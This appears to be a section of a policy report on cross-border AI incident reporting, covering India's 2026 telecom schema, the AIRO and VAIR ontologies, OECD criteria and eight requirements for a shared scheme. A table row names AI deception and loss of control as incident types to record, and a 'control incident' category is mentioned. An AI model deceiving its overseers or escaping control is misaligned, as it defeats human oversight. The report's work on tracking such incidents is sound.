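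In April 2026 the Government of India (2026) issued an official schema and taxonomy for AI incidents in telecommunications and critical digital infrastructure. The standard probably grew out of Agarwal and Nene's research, since its title is very close to that of their paper and Agarwal works at the government centre responsible for it. The centre plans to extend the standard to other sectors and promote it abroad through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. In June India proposed changes to a draft ITU (2026) recommendation on incident databases for broadband cable networks.

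Other sectors could reuse the fields in such a schema more easily than its categories. A hospital can record a product's version just as a phone company can, but it has little use for categories such as "core network" and "base station". *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) treats standards as only one of five things that countries need, along with laws, assessment procedures, tools and certification. The paper found no standard procedure for assessing an incident's severity or root cause.

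A more ambitious approach uses ontologies, which are machine-readable vocabularies that describe how concepts relate. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 general concepts, such as purpose, risk source and impact. The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds more specific ones, for a total of 402.

One example is Uber's identity check, which used facial recognition and reportedly failed to recognise some drivers from ethnic minorities, who then lost their work. The ontologies link the system to its capability, its purpose, the people it affects, and the resulting harm. A computer could then find every facial recognition system that had affected workers, even if the original reports used different words.

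The same researchers wrote rules that help decide whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act from five facts: its domain, purpose, capability, users, and the people subject to it. The ten-report example works the same way, with officials recording the facts once and working out the legal label from them. But Golpayegani and colleagues designed the ontologies for risk documentation and did not use Article 73 as a key source, so someone would still have to write the rules for serious incidents.

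There is limited evidence that ontologies work in practice. Golpayegani and colleagues tested theirs on one invented system and two real cases. They also analysed 63 works citing AIRO and found that 22 reused the ontology. Most of this reuse was in academic research, though IBM has used it too.

### What a workable scheme would need

These attempts, together with the problems in existing databases and laws, suggest eight requirements:

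1. a small core of observable facts
2. separate fields for cause, harm and severity
3. labels showing how certain each entry is
4. a rule for counting repeated events
5. version control for definitions and categories
6. published mappings between schemes
7. tests of whether different people classify incidents in the same way
8. an owner that maintains the scheme

The case for a core of facts is the strongest, because the ten reports show what officials lose without one. Finance has a partial precedent in FIRE's shared data fields. The OECD's criteria would need some changes to serve as the core of a cross-border report:

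| Fact | Why another country needs it | Position in the OECD's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | To check whether anyone there uses it | Optional |
| Countries where harm occurred | To know which authorities are involved | Optional |
| Countries where the product is available | To know whom to warn | No list; only an optional breadth of deployment |
| Deaths, serious injuries, minor injuries | To apply its own thresholds | Optional, without separating injuries by seriousness |
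| Stolen weights, loss of control or deception | To spot danger before harm | No specific field |
| Whether the harm is continuing | To decide how fast to act | No specific field |

Sidhu and colleagues' template is better in one respect, because it requires the model's name and version. But it has no field for the country, so it would also need changes before governments could use it to warn one another.

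Separate fields for cause and harm let the developer, the customer and the regulator in the hidden-commands case search the same record in different ways. The OECD's form does this fairly well because a reporter can choose several of six links between the AI system and the incident, but one of the six combines overreliance with intentional misuse. An incident in which a doctor trusts a wrong diagnosis needs a very different response from one in which a person uses facial recognition to spy on others, so overreliance and intentional misuse should be separate categories.

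Certainty labels are easy to add. Sidhu and colleagues ask reporters to mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, much as the GMF taxonomy does for causes. They also link the first report to later ones through a shared number, so a company can correct an early guess. A range would be even more useful for estimates, because a foreign official can learn more from "40 to 400 users" than from "estimated: 200". Certainty labels don't help if the question is unclear. For example, Sidhu and colleagues note that the "end date" in a European Commission template could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

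Countries need an explicit counting rule because they can reasonably count the same events differently. Suppose one faulty update causes wrong doses in seven Portuguese hospitals, four Canadian ones and one in Brazil. Portugal and Brazil count each hospital as an incident, while Canada counts each update. Adding their figures gives nine incidents, although one update affected 12 hospitals. A scheme could avoid this by giving each hospital's event its own number and all 12 a shared number for the cause, so that officials could count either events or causes. Investigators will often learn about a shared cause only later, so the links between events must be easy to change.

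The history of AIRO and VAIR supports version control for incident schemes. Their developers worked through seven successive versions of the AI Act. The general concepts changed little, but the specific ones kept changing, so the developers moved the specific concepts into a separate vocabulary. An incident scheme could likewise keep its core facts stable and attach a version to each label, such as "serious under the September 2025 draft guidance". Officials would then know which cases to recheck if the Commission's final guidance differs.

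Mappings remain useful if they record whether one category equals another, contains it or only overlaps with it. A death that makes an incident serious under the EU AI Act also makes it a serious AI incident for the OECD, so officials can translate the EU label into the OECD one in that case. The reverse translation can fail because the OECD counts serious harm to communities and the EU does not. A good mapping would mark "serious" in the EU and "critical" in California as overlapping, so that officials know to check the facts of the incident.

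People should test a mapping on real incidents before relying on it. Golpayegani and colleagues checked their ontologies for logical consistency and common design errors, but two officials can use a consistent vocabulary and still describe the same incident differently. The low agreement on severity in the MIT pilot suggests that some disagreement will remain even with detailed instructions. The tests should include officials from several countries, and the scheme's owner should rewrite or drop any core field they often disagree on.

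The owner of a shared format has to publish new versions, fix errors in the mappings and settle disputes about definitions. The OECD has the most experience with AI incidents and already runs an incident monitor, AIM. ISO has a broader membership, which includes China, but its standards take years to change. One body could maintain the format while each country kept its own reports, as in ETSI's design. Governments would accept this more easily than a central database, but it would not settle who warns other countries.

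### Cost and the danger of standardising too early

Companies and regulators would have to spend staff time and buy new software to adopt a common scheme. Perset and colleagues argue that waiting would cost more, but they give no cost estimates. Their claim is plausible because each new national system adds to the number that will later need changing. Adding a short core record to existing forms would be much cheaper than replacing them, and a company investigating an incident would need to find out most of the information in that record anyway.

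Standardising too early is a more serious worry. ISO/IEC 25870 will have taken more than two years if it meets its target date, and the field changes much faster than that. In October 2026, for example, American agencies introduced the "control incident", a category with no direct equivalent in the OECD's criteria from the year before. If a treaty fixed a full taxonomy today, officials might have to file the most important new cases under "other".

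This argument is strong against one fixed taxonomy but weaker against a common record. Officials will still want to know which product failed and how many people died, whatever categories they use in five years. The main danger is that a short record will favour harms that are easy to count. A form with boxes for deaths and dollars would capture little about the applicants in report 3 unless it also had a box for people affected without injury.

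A common record would also add to companies' worries about confidentiality, because it would contain more detail than a label. A developer might accept another government learning that a "critical safety incident" occurred but object to it learning the model's version and the number of people hurt.

A trial could show whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Perset and colleagues already encourage national authorities to test the OECD's framework. Three or four countries could fill in the same short record for a few hundred past incidents, then try to work out from the records how one another's laws classify each incident. If they usually succeeded, they would have little need for a single taxonomy. If they often failed, the incidents they got wrong would show which facts to add to the record or which legal definitions to reconcile.
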